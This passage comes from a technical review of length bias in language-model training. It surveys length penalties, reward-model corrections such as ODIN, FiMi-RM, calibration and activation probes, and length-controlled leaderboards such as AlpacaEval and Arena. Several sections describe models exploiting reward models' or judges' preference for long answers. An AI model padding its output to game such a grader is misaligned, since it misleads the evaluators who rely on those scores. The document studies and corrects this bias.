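which runs from +0.5 for the shortest response to −0.5 for the longest. A correct response receives s. A wrong one receives s only if s is negative, and otherwise 0, so a quick wrong answer earns no bonus. If all the responses have the same length, the length reward is zero. Training then multiplies the length reward by a weight and adds it to the correctness reward.

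Suppose four responses to one problem have 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 5,000 tokens, and the weight is 0.4 (an illustrative value). For the 4,000-token response, s = 0.5 − 3,000/4,000 = −0.25. This response is correct, so its total reward is 1 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.9. The update subtracts the average of the four totals, 0.475.

| Length | Answer | s | Length reward | Total reward | Total minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
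| 1,000 | correct | +0.50 | +0.50 | 1.20 | +0.725 |
| 2,000 | wrong | +0.25 | 0 | 0 | −0.475 |
| 4,000 | correct | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.90 | +0.425 |
| 5,000 | wrong | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.20 | −0.675 |

Without the length reward, the last column would read +0.5, −0.5, +0.5 and −0.5. The length reward makes training favour the short correct answer over the long one and discourage the long wrong answer more than the short one. Training still favours both correct answers over both wrong ones, as it would at any weight below 2.

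A group-relative reward adapts to difficulty, since a 4,000-token answer counts as short if the others are longer. But the penalty per token also depends on the lengths of the other responses. If the longest response in the example had run to 20,000 tokens, the 4,000-token answer would have scored +0.34 instead of −0.25. If the shortest and longest responses had differed by only 10 tokens, they would still have received +0.5 and −0.5. The penalty for each extra token therefore grows as a policy's answers become more similar in length.

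The team found that the length reward could slow early training, so they first trained without it and then added it at a constant strength.

### Should wrong answers pay?

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners*, give the best reason to penalise wrong answers for length, which is that many long ones are stuck in repetition. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on long traces, repetition accounted for over 60% of the wrong answers, and one response contained the word "wait" 577 times. Their most flexible penalty applies to every token of a wrong answer. Correct answers receive no penalty up to a threshold and a flat penalty of 0.3 beyond it. The prompt sets the threshold, so a user can ask for a short, moderate or long solution. Shortening a correct answer that is over the threshold raises its reward only if it gets under the threshold.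 With a threshold of 1,024 tokens, for example, correct answers of 1,100 and 4,000 tokens both lose 0.3.

The argument against length penalties is that when a group has no correct answer, length alone sets the advantages, so the policy learns to give up sooner on problems where longer exploration might eventually succeed. *Kimi k1.5*'s rule only softens this problem. In a group of wrong answers, the shorter half receives 0 and the longer half less than 0, so the shorter answers still score above the average. Penalties that never switch off can also cause answers to collapse.

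Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, exempt wrong answers and reduce the penalty on hard problems. If c of the eight responses in a group are correct, each correct response gets a length reward of

−0.2 · (1 − e^(−0.2c)) · z,

where z is the number of standard deviations by which its length exceeds the average correct response. One standard deviation of extra length costs 0.07 points when two responses are correct and 0.16 when all eight are. Responses that overrun the 16,000-token limit receive −1 instead of the 0 for an ordinary wrong answer, because about 10% of outputs in early experiments ran on in repetitive loops.

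To reduce padding directly, the method also uses a second model to find the sentence where a correct response first reaches its answer, and training gives less weight to the reasoning after that sentence. With three redundant steps, that text keeps about 61% of the response's advantage, so training still reinforces it, but less strongly. If the advantage were negative, the discount would instead weaken the penalty on this text. Tan and colleagues prevent this by clipping advantages so that a correct response never gets less than the smallest positive advantage in its group and a wrong response never gets more than zero. Unlike subtracting the mean, clipping changes what the policy optimises.

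*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) uses a length penalty to reduce verbosity in agents, which work through a task over many turns using software tools. The penalty applies only to successful runs. A turn of up to 2,000 tokens is not penalised. Beyond that, the penalty follows a cosine-shaped curve, reaching about 0.1 near 5,000 tokens and at most 0.2 for longer turns. The run's penalty is the average over its turns, so a run with two short turns, one of 5,000 tokens and one far longer would lose about (0 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.2)/4 = 0.075.

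Once every turn is under 2,000 tokens, the penalty no longer pushes the model to write less, so it doesn't discourage short answers. But because the penalty is averaged over turns, a run with one enormous turn and nine short ones is penalised by at most 0.02, and adding more short turns lowers the penalty even though the run gets longer. The formula also caps the total penalty at 0.3, which has no effect because the values being averaged are never larger than 0.2. The penalty was a small part of a larger training method, so the method's results can't show how well the penalty itself worked.

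### Tokens saved and accuracy

Zhang and colleagues looked for a penalty that shortens answers without hurting accuracy. They subtracted 0.1 · L/4,096, where L is the answer's length in tokens, from a reward worth up to 1, so an answer at the 4,096-token limit lost only 0.1. The table gives their results and those of Tan and colleagues, comparing GRPO without a length penalty to the penalised method. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition-style problems, and AIME is a much harder exam with 30 problems a year.

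| Model and test | Accuracy without → with | Average tokens without → with | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang: Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH500 | 68.2% → 71.4% | 686 → 496 | 28% |
| Zhang: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 70.0% → 71.2% | 672 → 405 | 40% |
| Zhang: DeepSeek-distilled 1.5B, MATH500 | 77.2% → 80.4% | 1,929 → 1,105 | 43% |
| Tan: DeepSeek-distilled 7B, MATH500 | 93.4% → 94.4% | 3,527 → 2,318 | 34% |
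| Tan: DeepSeek-distilled 7B, AIME 2024 | 55.0% → 52.7% | 9,913 → 6,580 | 34% |
| Tan: DeepSeek-distilled 7B, AIME 2025 | 42.0% → 39.2% | 10,709 → 7,092 | 34% |
| Tan: DeepSeek-distilled 1.5B, MATH500 | 86.8% → 87.2% | 4,208 → 2,762 | 34% |
| Tan: DeepSeek-distilled 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 33.5% → 30.8% | 10,609 → 7,732 | 27% |
| Tan: DeepSeek-distilled 1.5B, AIME 2025 | 27.3% → 24.8% | 10,668 → 7,649 | 28% |

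On MATH500, a length penalty cut token use by between a quarter and a half in every comparison, with no sign of lost accuracy. The evidence that accuracy improved is weaker. The gains range from 1.2 to 3.2 percentage points, and with 500 problems, each of Zhang and colleagues' accuracy figures has a standard error of about 2 points.

The penalty also wasn't the main reason answers got shorter in the DeepSeek-distilled model that Zhang and colleagues trained. Its answers averaged 5,770 tokens before training, and GRPO alone reduced that to 1,929. A 4,096-token limit during training can itself act as a harsh threshold penalty, because a response cut off before it gives an answer earns nothing for correctness. GRPO alone lowered the model's accuracy from 80.6% to 77.2%, while the run with the penalty ended at 80.4%.

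Much of the removed text was probably worthless. Zhang and colleagues also tried raising the probability of the token that ends a response, which requires no training. This cut the same model's answers from about 5,870 tokens to 2,616 and left accuracy at about 81%. Any reward penalty for a model this repetitive should beat that baseline before we credit it with teaching concise reasoning.

On AIME, the penalised models scored 2.3 to 2.8 percentage points below plain GRPO in all four comparisons. Each exam has only 30 problems, which Tan and colleagues sampled 16 times each, so no single gap is conclusive, but the direction is consistent. Three other shortening methods they tested on the 7B model also scored below plain GRPO on both exams. Compared with its scores before any reinforcement learning, the penalised 7B model gained 3.1 points on AIME 2024 and lost 0.6 on AIME 2025, so the penalty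 removed part of the gain that training would otherwise have brought on hard problems.

Tan and colleagues suggest that shortening may remove steps that complex problems need. Their difficulty adjustment should have guarded against this, yet the 7B model's answers shrank by 34% on both AIME and MATH500. The adjustment changes the length penalty for each problem during training, but a single policy learns from all the problems, so a habit of stopping early on easy ones may carry over to hard ones. The figures also cover only accuracy and length, so they would not show a side effect such as the rise in stated confidence that Lamparth and colleagues saw under a length penalty.

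## Reward models rebuilt to ignore or dislike length

A length penalty leaves the reward model's preference for long answers in place and offsets it with a second term. Other methods try to remove the preference from the reward model itself, by changing how it is trained, correcting its scores afterwards or editing its internal activations. Most aim to make the reward model neutral about length. The exceptions are CoLD, a method for models that grade reasoning step by step, and reward models that give verbosity a negative weight.

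### Separating length from quality in training

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained two reward models together on the same comparisons. The main model had 7 billion parameters. The other, the bias-only expert, had 560 million, used a higher learning rate and was given text blurred by random noise, so that it would learn crude patterns such as length and little else. They multiplied the two models' outputs, a technique called a product of experts, and fitted the product to people's choices. They then discarded the bias-only expert and ran PPO with the main model alone.

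In the standard form of this technique, multiplying two probabilities amounts to adding the scores behind them. The bias-only expert's score therefore acts as the length term does in Park and colleagues' version of DPO, and the main model learns less from choices that length can explain. Here, though, a small network estimates the term, so nobody has to set λ.

The method aims to make the reward neutral to length, and it partly succeeds. On Anthropic's dialogue prompts, ordinary PPO made the answers of an Alpaca model (a Llama model fine-tuned on instructions) 34% longer, while PPO with the main expert made them 14% longer. Human annotators preferred the answers of the model trained with the main expert 57% of the time, counting ties as half. The main expert's scores still rose with length, however. Their rank correlation with length fell from 0.39 to 0.24 in one reward model and only from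 0.26 to 0.24 in another.

The bias-only expert is restricted to length only by its small size and the noise. When Shen and colleagues tried larger models, its accuracy at predicting people's choices rose from 56% at 560 million parameters to 67% at 7.1 billion, within a percentage point of the main expert's. Always picking the longer response would be right about 58% of the time on similar data, so a large bias-only expert must learn about more than length. The main expert may then learn less about quality.

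Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, made the separation explicit. Their reward model has two output layers, or heads, which read the same internal features. One gives a quality score Q and the other a length score S. Training fits the sum Q + S to people's choices with the Bradley–Terry loss and adds a term computed over each batch of responses:

|correlation of Q with length| − correlation of S with length.

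This term is lowest, at −1, when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score has a perfect one. A further term pushes the weights of the two heads towards being at right angles to each other. A quality head with all its weights at zero would satisfy both terms, so the researchers normalise the weights to rule that out. After training they discard the length head, so the aim is again a reward that is neutral to length.

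This loss uses a linear correlation, but Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* that length bias is nonlinear. Their method, FiMi-RM, starts with an ordinary reward model and trains a small network to predict its scores from length alone. In their dialogue data, the resulting curve rises almost linearly up to 100 tokens, flattens between 100 and 200, and has no clear trend beyond that. The reward model then trains further on people's choices, with an added loss that penalises any correlation between its scores and the curve. Every eight steps, training switches between updating the reward model and refitting the curve.

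The shape of the curve also matters for simpler corrections. A fixed penalty per token that cancels the bias among short answers keeps deducting points beyond 200 tokens, where there is little bias left to cancel, so it becomes a counter-bias for long answers.

### Zero correlation is not neutrality

Both papers split their test comparisons according to whether the response people preferred was the longer one. A reward model that favours length is more accurate when people preferred the longer response than when they preferred the shorter one. The table gives each model's accuracy on both groups. The last column, calculated from the other figures, estimates how often each model picks the longer of two responses of different lengths. The Anthropic figures are for 7-billion-parameter models.

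| Test data | Chooser | Accuracy, preferred response longer | Accuracy, rejected response longer | Picks the longer response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | People | – | – | 66% |
| OpenAssistant | Ordinary reward model | 86.8% | 39.3% | 78% |
| OpenAssistant | Two-headed model | 82.4% | 45.4% | 73% |
| Anthropic dialogues | People | – | – | 59% |
| Anthropic dialogues | Ordinary reward model | 80.1% | 58.7% | 64% |
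| Anthropic dialogues | Two-headed model | 78.7% | 60.0% | 63% |
| Anthropic dialogues | FiMi-RM | 71.2% | 67.4% | 55% |

On the OpenAssistant data, the correlation between the two-headed model's quality score and length was −0.03. But the model still picked the longer response more often than people did, and when people preferred the shorter one, it matched their choice less than half the time. The correlation pools responses to all prompts, whereas training depends on comparing responses to the same prompt. If hard questions tend to get long answers and low scores, the pooled correlation can be zero even if the model tends to give the longer of two answers to the same question a higher score.

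FiMi-RM came much closer to balance, but its overall accuracy fell from 70.8% to 69.0%. Some loss is expected, because people in this dataset chose the longer response more often than not, and a model that ignores length can't use that pattern to predict their choices. Whether accuracy drops slightly or stays the same is therefore only weak evidence about the merits of a correction.

Comparing the trained policies is a better test, and Chen and colleagues did so at matched average lengths so that answers could not win on length alone. Eight students rated answers to 60 prompts at each of three lengths, from about 220 to 265 tokens. They preferred the policies trained with the two-headed model to those trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty, and the gap grew with length. The two-headed model also gave better results in GPT-4's ratings at average lengths of 210 tokens or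 more, even though the researchers used more computing to tune the ordinary one.

Zhao and colleagues measured the length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often a judge would prefer a model's answers if they were as long as its rival's. With Best-of-8, the reward model FiMi-RM raised this rate from 70.3% to 72.8% and cut the average answer from 170 tokens to 146. Relabelling the DPO data with FiMi-RM raised the rate from 68.1% to 70.2% and shortened answers from 180 tokens to 140. With a smaller model, DPO answers became 12% shorter but the win rate barely changed, so the evidence that FiMi-RM shortens answers is stronger than the evidence that it improves them.

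### Subtracting a curve from the scores

Developers often use reward models that others have trained, and they may lack the data to retrain them. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct only the scores. They treat each score as the sum of two parts,

score = true quality + bias(length),

and estimate the bias from a large batch of responses that the reward model has already scored. For any given length, their method takes the responses closest to that length, gives the nearest ones the most weight and fits a straight line through their scores. It then repeats the fit with less weight on outliers. Together these local fits form a smooth curve showing the typical score at each length, and the calibrated score is the original minus the curve.

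Suppose the curve gives a typical score of 1.0 for 500-character answers and 2.0 for 1,500-character answers. A 500-character answer scores 1.4 and a 1,500-character answer scores 2.2. Calibration subtracts the typical score for each length, leaving 0.4 and 0.2, so the shorter answer wins.

This is a neutral correction, and it succeeds when measured by pooled correlation. Across 33 reward models on RewardBench, a set of test comparisons, the average size of the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. A fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character reduced it only to 0.21, partly because it made some models favour short answers. Accuracy on RewardBench also rose. According to the paper's text, the largest average gain, 3.11 points, came from a variant that applies the fixed penalty first and then the calibration. The largest loss for any model was about one point.

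The fixed penalty did badly because reward models score on different scales. Huang and colleagues had reward models rank 184 language models and compared the rankings with an established leaderboard. For one reward model, the fixed penalty lowered the rank correlation with the leaderboard from 0.89 to 0.72, while calibration raised it to 0.93. For another, the penalty was so small relative to the scores that it changed nothing. Calibration avoids this problem because its fitted curve adapts to each reward model's scale.

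In training, calibration had less of an advantage over the penalty. The researchers sampled five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, used the scores to pick the best and worst, and trained on those pairs with DPO. The table shows the results with one of the two reward models they tried.

| | Before DPO | Original scores | Fixed penalty | Calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, length-controlled win rate | 23.9% | 41.8% | 50.0% | 51.4% |
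| Llama 3 8B, average characters | 1,967 | 2,404 | 1,989 | 1,867 |
| Gemma 2 9B, length-controlled win rate | 47.0% | 62.8% | 67.5% | 69.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, average characters | 1,521 | 2,365 | 1,491 | 1,798 |

For Llama, the fixed penalty alone produced more than four-fifths of the improvement. With the calibrated scores, Llama's answers ended up 5% shorter than before DPO and Gemma's 18% longer, even though the correction was neutral by construction on the batch of scores.

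The same procedure works for any feature that a program can count. When the researchers fitted the curve to the number of headings, lists and bold phrases in a response, accuracy on RewardBench rose by an average of 1.86 points.

### Removing a direction from the activations

A reward model turns a response into a long list of numbers, its activations, and the output head converts that list into a score. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, look for verbosity in the activations. They collect pairs of correct answers to the same question, one concise and one verbose, and subtract the average activation of the concise answers from that of the verbose ones. Scaled to length one, the difference is a direction p, called a linear probe. The correction removes the part of each activation h that lies along it:

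corrected h = h − (p · h) p.

If the output head is linear, with weights w, the score changes from w · h to

w · h − (w · p)(p · h).

The factor p · h measures how far the response lies in the verbose direction, and w · p measures how much the head rewards that direction. The correction lowers the scores of verbose responses when w · p is positive, and raises them when w · p is negative because the reward model penalises verbosity. A fixed penalty doesn't adjust to the reward model in this way, so λ has to be set with the right sign as well as the right size.

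Fein and colleagues require only that length make no difference to scores when correctness stays the same; scores may still be related to length in general. To test this, they used GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. For each problem, a Llama model produced a wrong answer (184 words on average), a concise correct answer (171 words) and a verbose version of the correct answer (477 words). An unbiased reward model should rank the concise and verbose correct answers above the wrong one equally often.

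None of the five reward models passed. The oldest, based on the small language model DeBERTa, did no better than chance with concise answers but usually picked the correct answer when it was verbose. Several newer ones had the opposite fault and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a verbose correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, which apparently created a bias against them. The probe narrowed the gap in both kinds of model.

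On RewardBench 2, a newer and broader set of comparisons, the probe cut the DeBERTa model's rank correlation with length from 0.61 to 0.07. For Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the models that penalised verbosity in the maths test, the probe raised the correlation slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31. A developer who saw only the initial 0.27 would have concluded that the model favoured long answers and added a length penalty, worsening its bias against verbosity.

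The side effects look small, but the test for them was lenient. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, and the researchers showed only that the loss was below five points, which is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard. The maths probe may also not suit every kind of prompt. The researchers built a new probe from open-ended questions for a Best-of-N test on such questions. In that test, the new probe left less length bias within prompts than the calibration of Huang and colleagues.

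### A penalty inside a step-by-step grader

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, tackle the bias of process reward models towards wordier steps. They describe their goal as a score that does not change with length when correctness stays the same. Their formula goes further. For a step with L tokens it gives

corrected score = r · s − c · s − αL = s · (r − c) − αL,

where r is the grader's score, between 0 and 1, and s is the output of a second network, the bias estimator, also between 0 and 1. The constants c and α set the strength of the two corrections. As in the product of experts, the estimator reads noisy text so that it will learn about length and not about meaning. The two networks train together to predict whether a step is correct. Extra loss terms weaken the link between r and length and strengthen the link between s and length.

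The last term, −αL, is an ordinary length penalty, so CoLD contains a counter-bias whatever its stated goal. The effect of the other terms depends on c. Suppose s rises with length, as intended, and c = 1.1, the value the paper recommends for general use. Since r is always below 1.1, a longer step loses points. If padding raises s from 0.3 to 0.6, a step with r = 0.9 loses 0.06 and a step with r = 0.2 loses 0.27. At c = 0.7, which worked best for one of the models tested, the step with r = 0.9 would gain 0.06.

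For each MATH500 problem in the main test, the grader chose among 16 solutions from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table separates the parts of the method.

| Grader | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 44.8% | 556 |
| Estimator with joint training, no length penalty | 48.2% | 495 |
| Full method | 49.2% | 313 |

The estimator and joint training produced most of the accuracy gain, and the penalty produced most of the reduction in length. Used alone, the penalty shortened the chosen solutions to 495 tokens without improving accuracy.

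The test favours corrections for length. Eight of the 16 solutions were originals and the other eight were copies with steps duplicated or reworded at greater length, so a grader could save many tokens just by choosing an original over its copy. In a check of 300 rewritten sentences, 95% had kept their meaning. The shorter solutions are therefore good evidence that the grader can recognise padding, but weaker evidence of how many tokens it would save on ordinary samples.

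The penalty can also be too strong. The full method used α = 0.0001, which deducts 0.01 points from a 100-token step. At ten times that value, solutions shrank to 254 tokens and accuracy fell to 48.6%. At a hundred times, accuracy fell to 42.4%, below that of the uncorrected grader.

### Negative weights for verbosity

Some reward models score a response on several attributes, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and combine the scores in a weighted sum. Chen and colleagues in effect give their length score a weight of zero. A negative weight instead penalises verbosity.

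In this illustration, helpfulness and correctness both have a weight of 1, and the model rates each attribute from 0 to 4.

| Response | Helpfulness | Correctness | Verbosity | Total, verbosity weight 0 | Total, weight −0.1 | Total, weight −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 3.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| Detailed | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 6.9 | 6.6 | 6.0 |

The ranking reverses once the verbosity weight goes below −0.2, where the penalty for two extra points of verbosity exactly cancels the 0.4-point lead in helpfulness. At −0.3 the concise response ranks higher, although the model rates it as less helpful and no more correct.

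A negative weight may only correct for a helpfulness rating that itself favours length. If padding accounts for 0.2 of the detailed response's 0.4-point lead, a weight of −0.1 removes that 0.2 and leaves the real lead. Only the part of a weight beyond −0.1 is then a counter-bias. The sign of a published weight therefore doesn't show whether a reward model contains a neutral correction or a counter-bias. To find out, a developer would have to pad responses without adding content and check whether the total reward changes.

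Attribute scores have one advantage over token counts when raters judge verbosity against what the prompt asks for, because a long report that a user requested need not count as verbose. If raters just rate longer text as more verbose, the weight works much like a length penalty.

### If longer answers really are better

The subtractive methods assume that true quality does not depend on length. Huang and colleagues state this formally as a requirement that, for any two lengths, the average difference in true quality between responses of those lengths is zero. The curve of typical scores consists entirely of bias only if this requirement holds.

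In the calibration example, the curve rose by 1.0 between 500 and 1,500 characters. Suppose half of that rise is real, because longer answers in the batch contain more useful information. The long answer led by 0.8 points, so removing only the spurious 0.5 would leave it ahead by 0.3, but subtracting the whole curve puts it behind by 0.2. The corrected scores show no trend with length in the batch, but relative to true quality they have a counter-bias of 0.5 points against the long answer.

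The methods that act during training have the same weakness, since a loss that penalises any correlation with length can't distinguish padding from detail. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often rate thorough explanations above brief ones and sometimes ask for long answers. Huang and colleagues offer a constant for subtracting only part of the curve, but the right fraction can't be determined from the scores alone. Zheng and colleagues describe another method, Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation, which splits the reward into length and quality and recombines them differently for each query, so that length can count for the queries where it matters.

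The probe makes a weaker assumption. It compares only correct answers, so it doesn't rule out that long answers are correct more often. But it still gives no value to anything the verbose version adds, which is reasonable when grading a sum but less so when explaining one to a beginner.

When Zheng and colleagues applied the local regression to their step-by-step grader, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 44.8% to 39.0%, and the chosen solutions became longer. Accuracy also fell with the two other models they used to write solutions. They don't explain the failure, but fitting a single curve to all the problems could cause it. If hard problems have longer steps and lower scores, the curve slopes downwards even though padding any given step raises its score, so subtracting the curve would reward length.

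## Length-controlled scores for comparing models

The scores developers use to compare whole models can also favour length, as reward models do. AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark, has a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. For each pair, the judge gives the probability that the model's answer is better, and the average is the model's win rate. The judge favours long answers, so telling a model to write more can raise its win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) keeps the same judge but corrects the score for length. It estimates the result if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's, much as Stiennon and colleagues (2020) estimated results at equal length for summaries.

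### Three terms, one of them set to zero

Their regression predicts the judge's preference on instruction x as

P(model m beats baseline b) = σ(model term + length term + instruction term),

where σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model and

- model term = θₘ − θ_b
- length term = φ · tanh((Lₘ − L_b)/s)
- instruction term = (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ.

The model term is the difference in general strength, and it is the same for every instruction.

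The length term divides the difference in length between the two answers, Lₘ − L_b, by s, the standard deviation of such differences. The tanh function then flattens large values. A lead of one standard deviation counts as 0.76, two as 0.96 and three as nearly 1, so padding an answer that is already much longer than the other barely changes the term. Each model has its own coefficient φ. If a model's longer answers win no more often than its shorter ones, φ is close to zero and the correction has little effect.

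In the instruction term, γₓ measures how difficult instruction x is for the baseline, and the ψ values set how much that difficulty matters for each model. A baseline that is unusually good at coding will win more often on coding tasks regardless of response length, and accounting for this makes the other estimates more precise. Dubois and colleagues estimate γₓ once from all the models together, then fit the remaining coefficients separately for each model. Adding a new model to the leaderboard therefore leaves existing scores unchanged.

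To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero and average what remains over the instructions:

100 · average of σ(θₘ − θ_b + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ).

This correction is neutral and gives no bonus for brevity. It also keeps two useful properties of an ordinary win rate: the baseline scores 50% against itself, and if one model beats another 70% of the time, the second beats the first 30%.

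The table works through three instructions with invented numbers: a model term of −0.8, φ = 0.6 and s = 1,000 characters.

| Instruction | Length difference | Length term | Instruction term | Win probability | With length term at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +700 | +0.36 | +0.50 | 51.6% | 42.6% |
| B | +700 | +0.36 | −0.50 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| C | −300 | −0.17 | 0 | 27.4% | 31.0% |
| Average | | | | 35.7% | 31.7% |

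The model loses 4 points overall because it usually wrote more than the baseline, although it gains on instruction C, where it wrote less.

A real entry on the March 2024 leaderboard changed by a similar amount. Snorkel's version of Mistral, trained with DPO and submitting the best of 16 samples, averaged 2,616 characters per answer, compared with the baseline's 2,049. Correcting for length lowered its win rate from 34.9% to 30.0% and moved it down eight places. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged only 1,140 characters, and its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, about level with the Mistral model's. Open models trained with RLHF lost the most places, and Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with those models having exploited the judge's bias towards longer answers.

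### Does the correction work?

Dubois and colleagues prompted six models either to be as concise as possible while keeping all the necessary information, or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows how much each request changed the win rate, in percentage points, compared with the standard prompt.

| Model | Detail, raw | Detail, length-controlled | Concision, raw | Concision, length-controlled |
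|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +14.3 | +1.6 | −27.1 | −8.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | +6.3 | −0.5 | −4.6 | −0.7 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | +7.4 | +3.6 | −6.4 | −8.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | +8.7 | +5.0 | −6.5 | −7.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +3.6 | +2.7 | −1.8 | −3.5 |
| Alpaca 7B | +0.3 | +0.9 | −0.6 | −1.4 |

Asking GPT-4 Turbo for detail raised its raw win rate by 14.3 points but its length-controlled win rate by only 1.6. Length control also shrank the gain for every other model except Alpaca. Asking for detail still raised Claude 2.1's length-controlled win rate by 5 points.

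The results for concise answers are harder to interpret. In the last four rows, asking for concision lowered scores by more percentage points after the correction than before it. This is partly because the correction raises these scores into a range where the same change in odds produces a larger change in percentage. The concise answers may also have left out something useful, in which case they deserved to lose.

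The second test measured agreement with people. On Chatbot Arena, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Across 38 models, length control raised the Spearman rank correlation between AlpacaEval and the Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The bootstrap p-value for the improvement was 0.07, so the evidence is only suggestive. Arena voters also favour longer answers, so the higher correlation suggests that AlpacaEval's judge favoured them more strongly than the voters did. It can't show how much of the voters' preference for length was justified.

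### Style control on Chatbot Arena

The Arena's own correction dates from LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the research group that then ran the site. The Arena's ranking already came from a Bradley–Terry regression on users' votes, and LMSYS added four style features to it:

P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + w₄z₄).

The features z compare the two answers' token counts and their numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. The strengths θ are fitted together with the style weights w and give the style-controlled ranking.

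Each feature is the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum, then normalised. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this scale before normalisation, and answers of 20 and 40 tokens by 0.33. AlpacaEval's formula treats both gaps of 20 tokens alike. The Arena also uses one length weight for all models, whereas AlpacaEval fits one for each model. A shared weight is estimated from far more comparisons, but it assumes that extra length gives every model the same advantage.

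Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If normalising means dividing by the standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer would beat an otherwise equal rival about 56% of the time. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the weight on lists rose to 0.111. Answers with more lists tend to be longer, so the weight on lists includes some of length's effect when length is left out.

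Controlling for all four features lowered GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Formatting affected Opus's rank more than length did. Controlling for length alone raised it to 14th, while controlling for formatting alone raised it to 8th.

The site, now called Arena, still uses this regression. In December 2025, when it was called LMArena, it released *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind its leaderboards. The code extends the Bradley–Terry model to handle such features. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, an independent tracker, lists the controlled version as the default view for text. Arena has also extended the method to emotional tone.

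Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records two changes that show how much such a correction depends on where it is used. In August 2025 the search leaderboard went back to the ordinary regression by default, because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on chat. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from comparisons inserted into ordinary chats. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns, so Arena added a feature to the regression for each bias. Other leaderboards have adopted the approach, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking that controls for length, formatting and loading time.

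### How the scores enter training

Both scores influence training through the choices developers make between runs, not as part of the reward. Live votes are too expensive for everyday development, as Dubois and colleagues note, so developers mostly rely on automatic benchmarks. *RainbowPO* (2024), which combines several variants of DPO, describes AlpacaEval as widely adopted for developing models. *SP^2DPO* (2026), another variant, reports both raw and length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates.

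The previous section described two uses of the length-controlled score to compare reward models. Huang and colleagues used it to test calibrated scores, and Zhao and colleagues used it to test FiMi-RM. Researchers can also use it to choose the strength of a penalty. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), by researchers at Meta and New York University, includes results for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained with plain DPO and with Park and colleagues' length penalty at two strengths.

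| Training | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 8.6% | 13.1% | 211 |
| Penalty coefficient 0.01 | 7.5% | 11.3% | 204 |
| Penalty coefficient 0.1 | 8.0% | 13.6% | 187 |

A developer choosing by raw win rate would drop the penalty, while one choosing by the controlled rate would use the stronger setting. With 805 instructions, each rate has a standard error of about 1 point, so the stronger penalty's half-point lead over plain DPO could easily be due to chance.

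The same researchers used win rates to choose among checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training. They saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and at the end of each epoch, and GPT-4 Turbo compared its answers with the previous checkpoint's on 253 validation prompts. A judge that favours longer answers will tend to pass a checkpoint whose answers are longer but no better. The researchers guarded against this by averaging the win rate with one from prompts that set a word limit, and they stopped training when the average fell.

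Picking the highest-scoring of many runs is like Best-of-N, but with models instead of responses. The more checkpoints, reward models and penalty strengths a developer tries, the more likely the winner leads because of a flaw in the score. A win rate can also look the same whether a correction removed a bias or moved it to another habit. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found no evidence in any of them that could show which had happened.

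### Answers the model never wrote

The length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model would beat the baseline if its answers were as long as the baseline's. The June 2023 GPT-4 scored 30.2%, but its users would have read answers little more than half that length.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the estimate also needs each model to have written both relatively long and relatively short answers. AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. Suppose every answer from a model is 1,000 characters longer than the baseline's, give or take 200. The tanh function then turns nearly every difference into almost exactly 1, and the regression can't separate the effect of verbosity from the effect of quality. Dubois and colleagues penalise large values of φ, so the model term absorbs most of the effect. A uniformly verbose model therefore keeps much of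 the unearned advantage that an occasionally verbose model loses.

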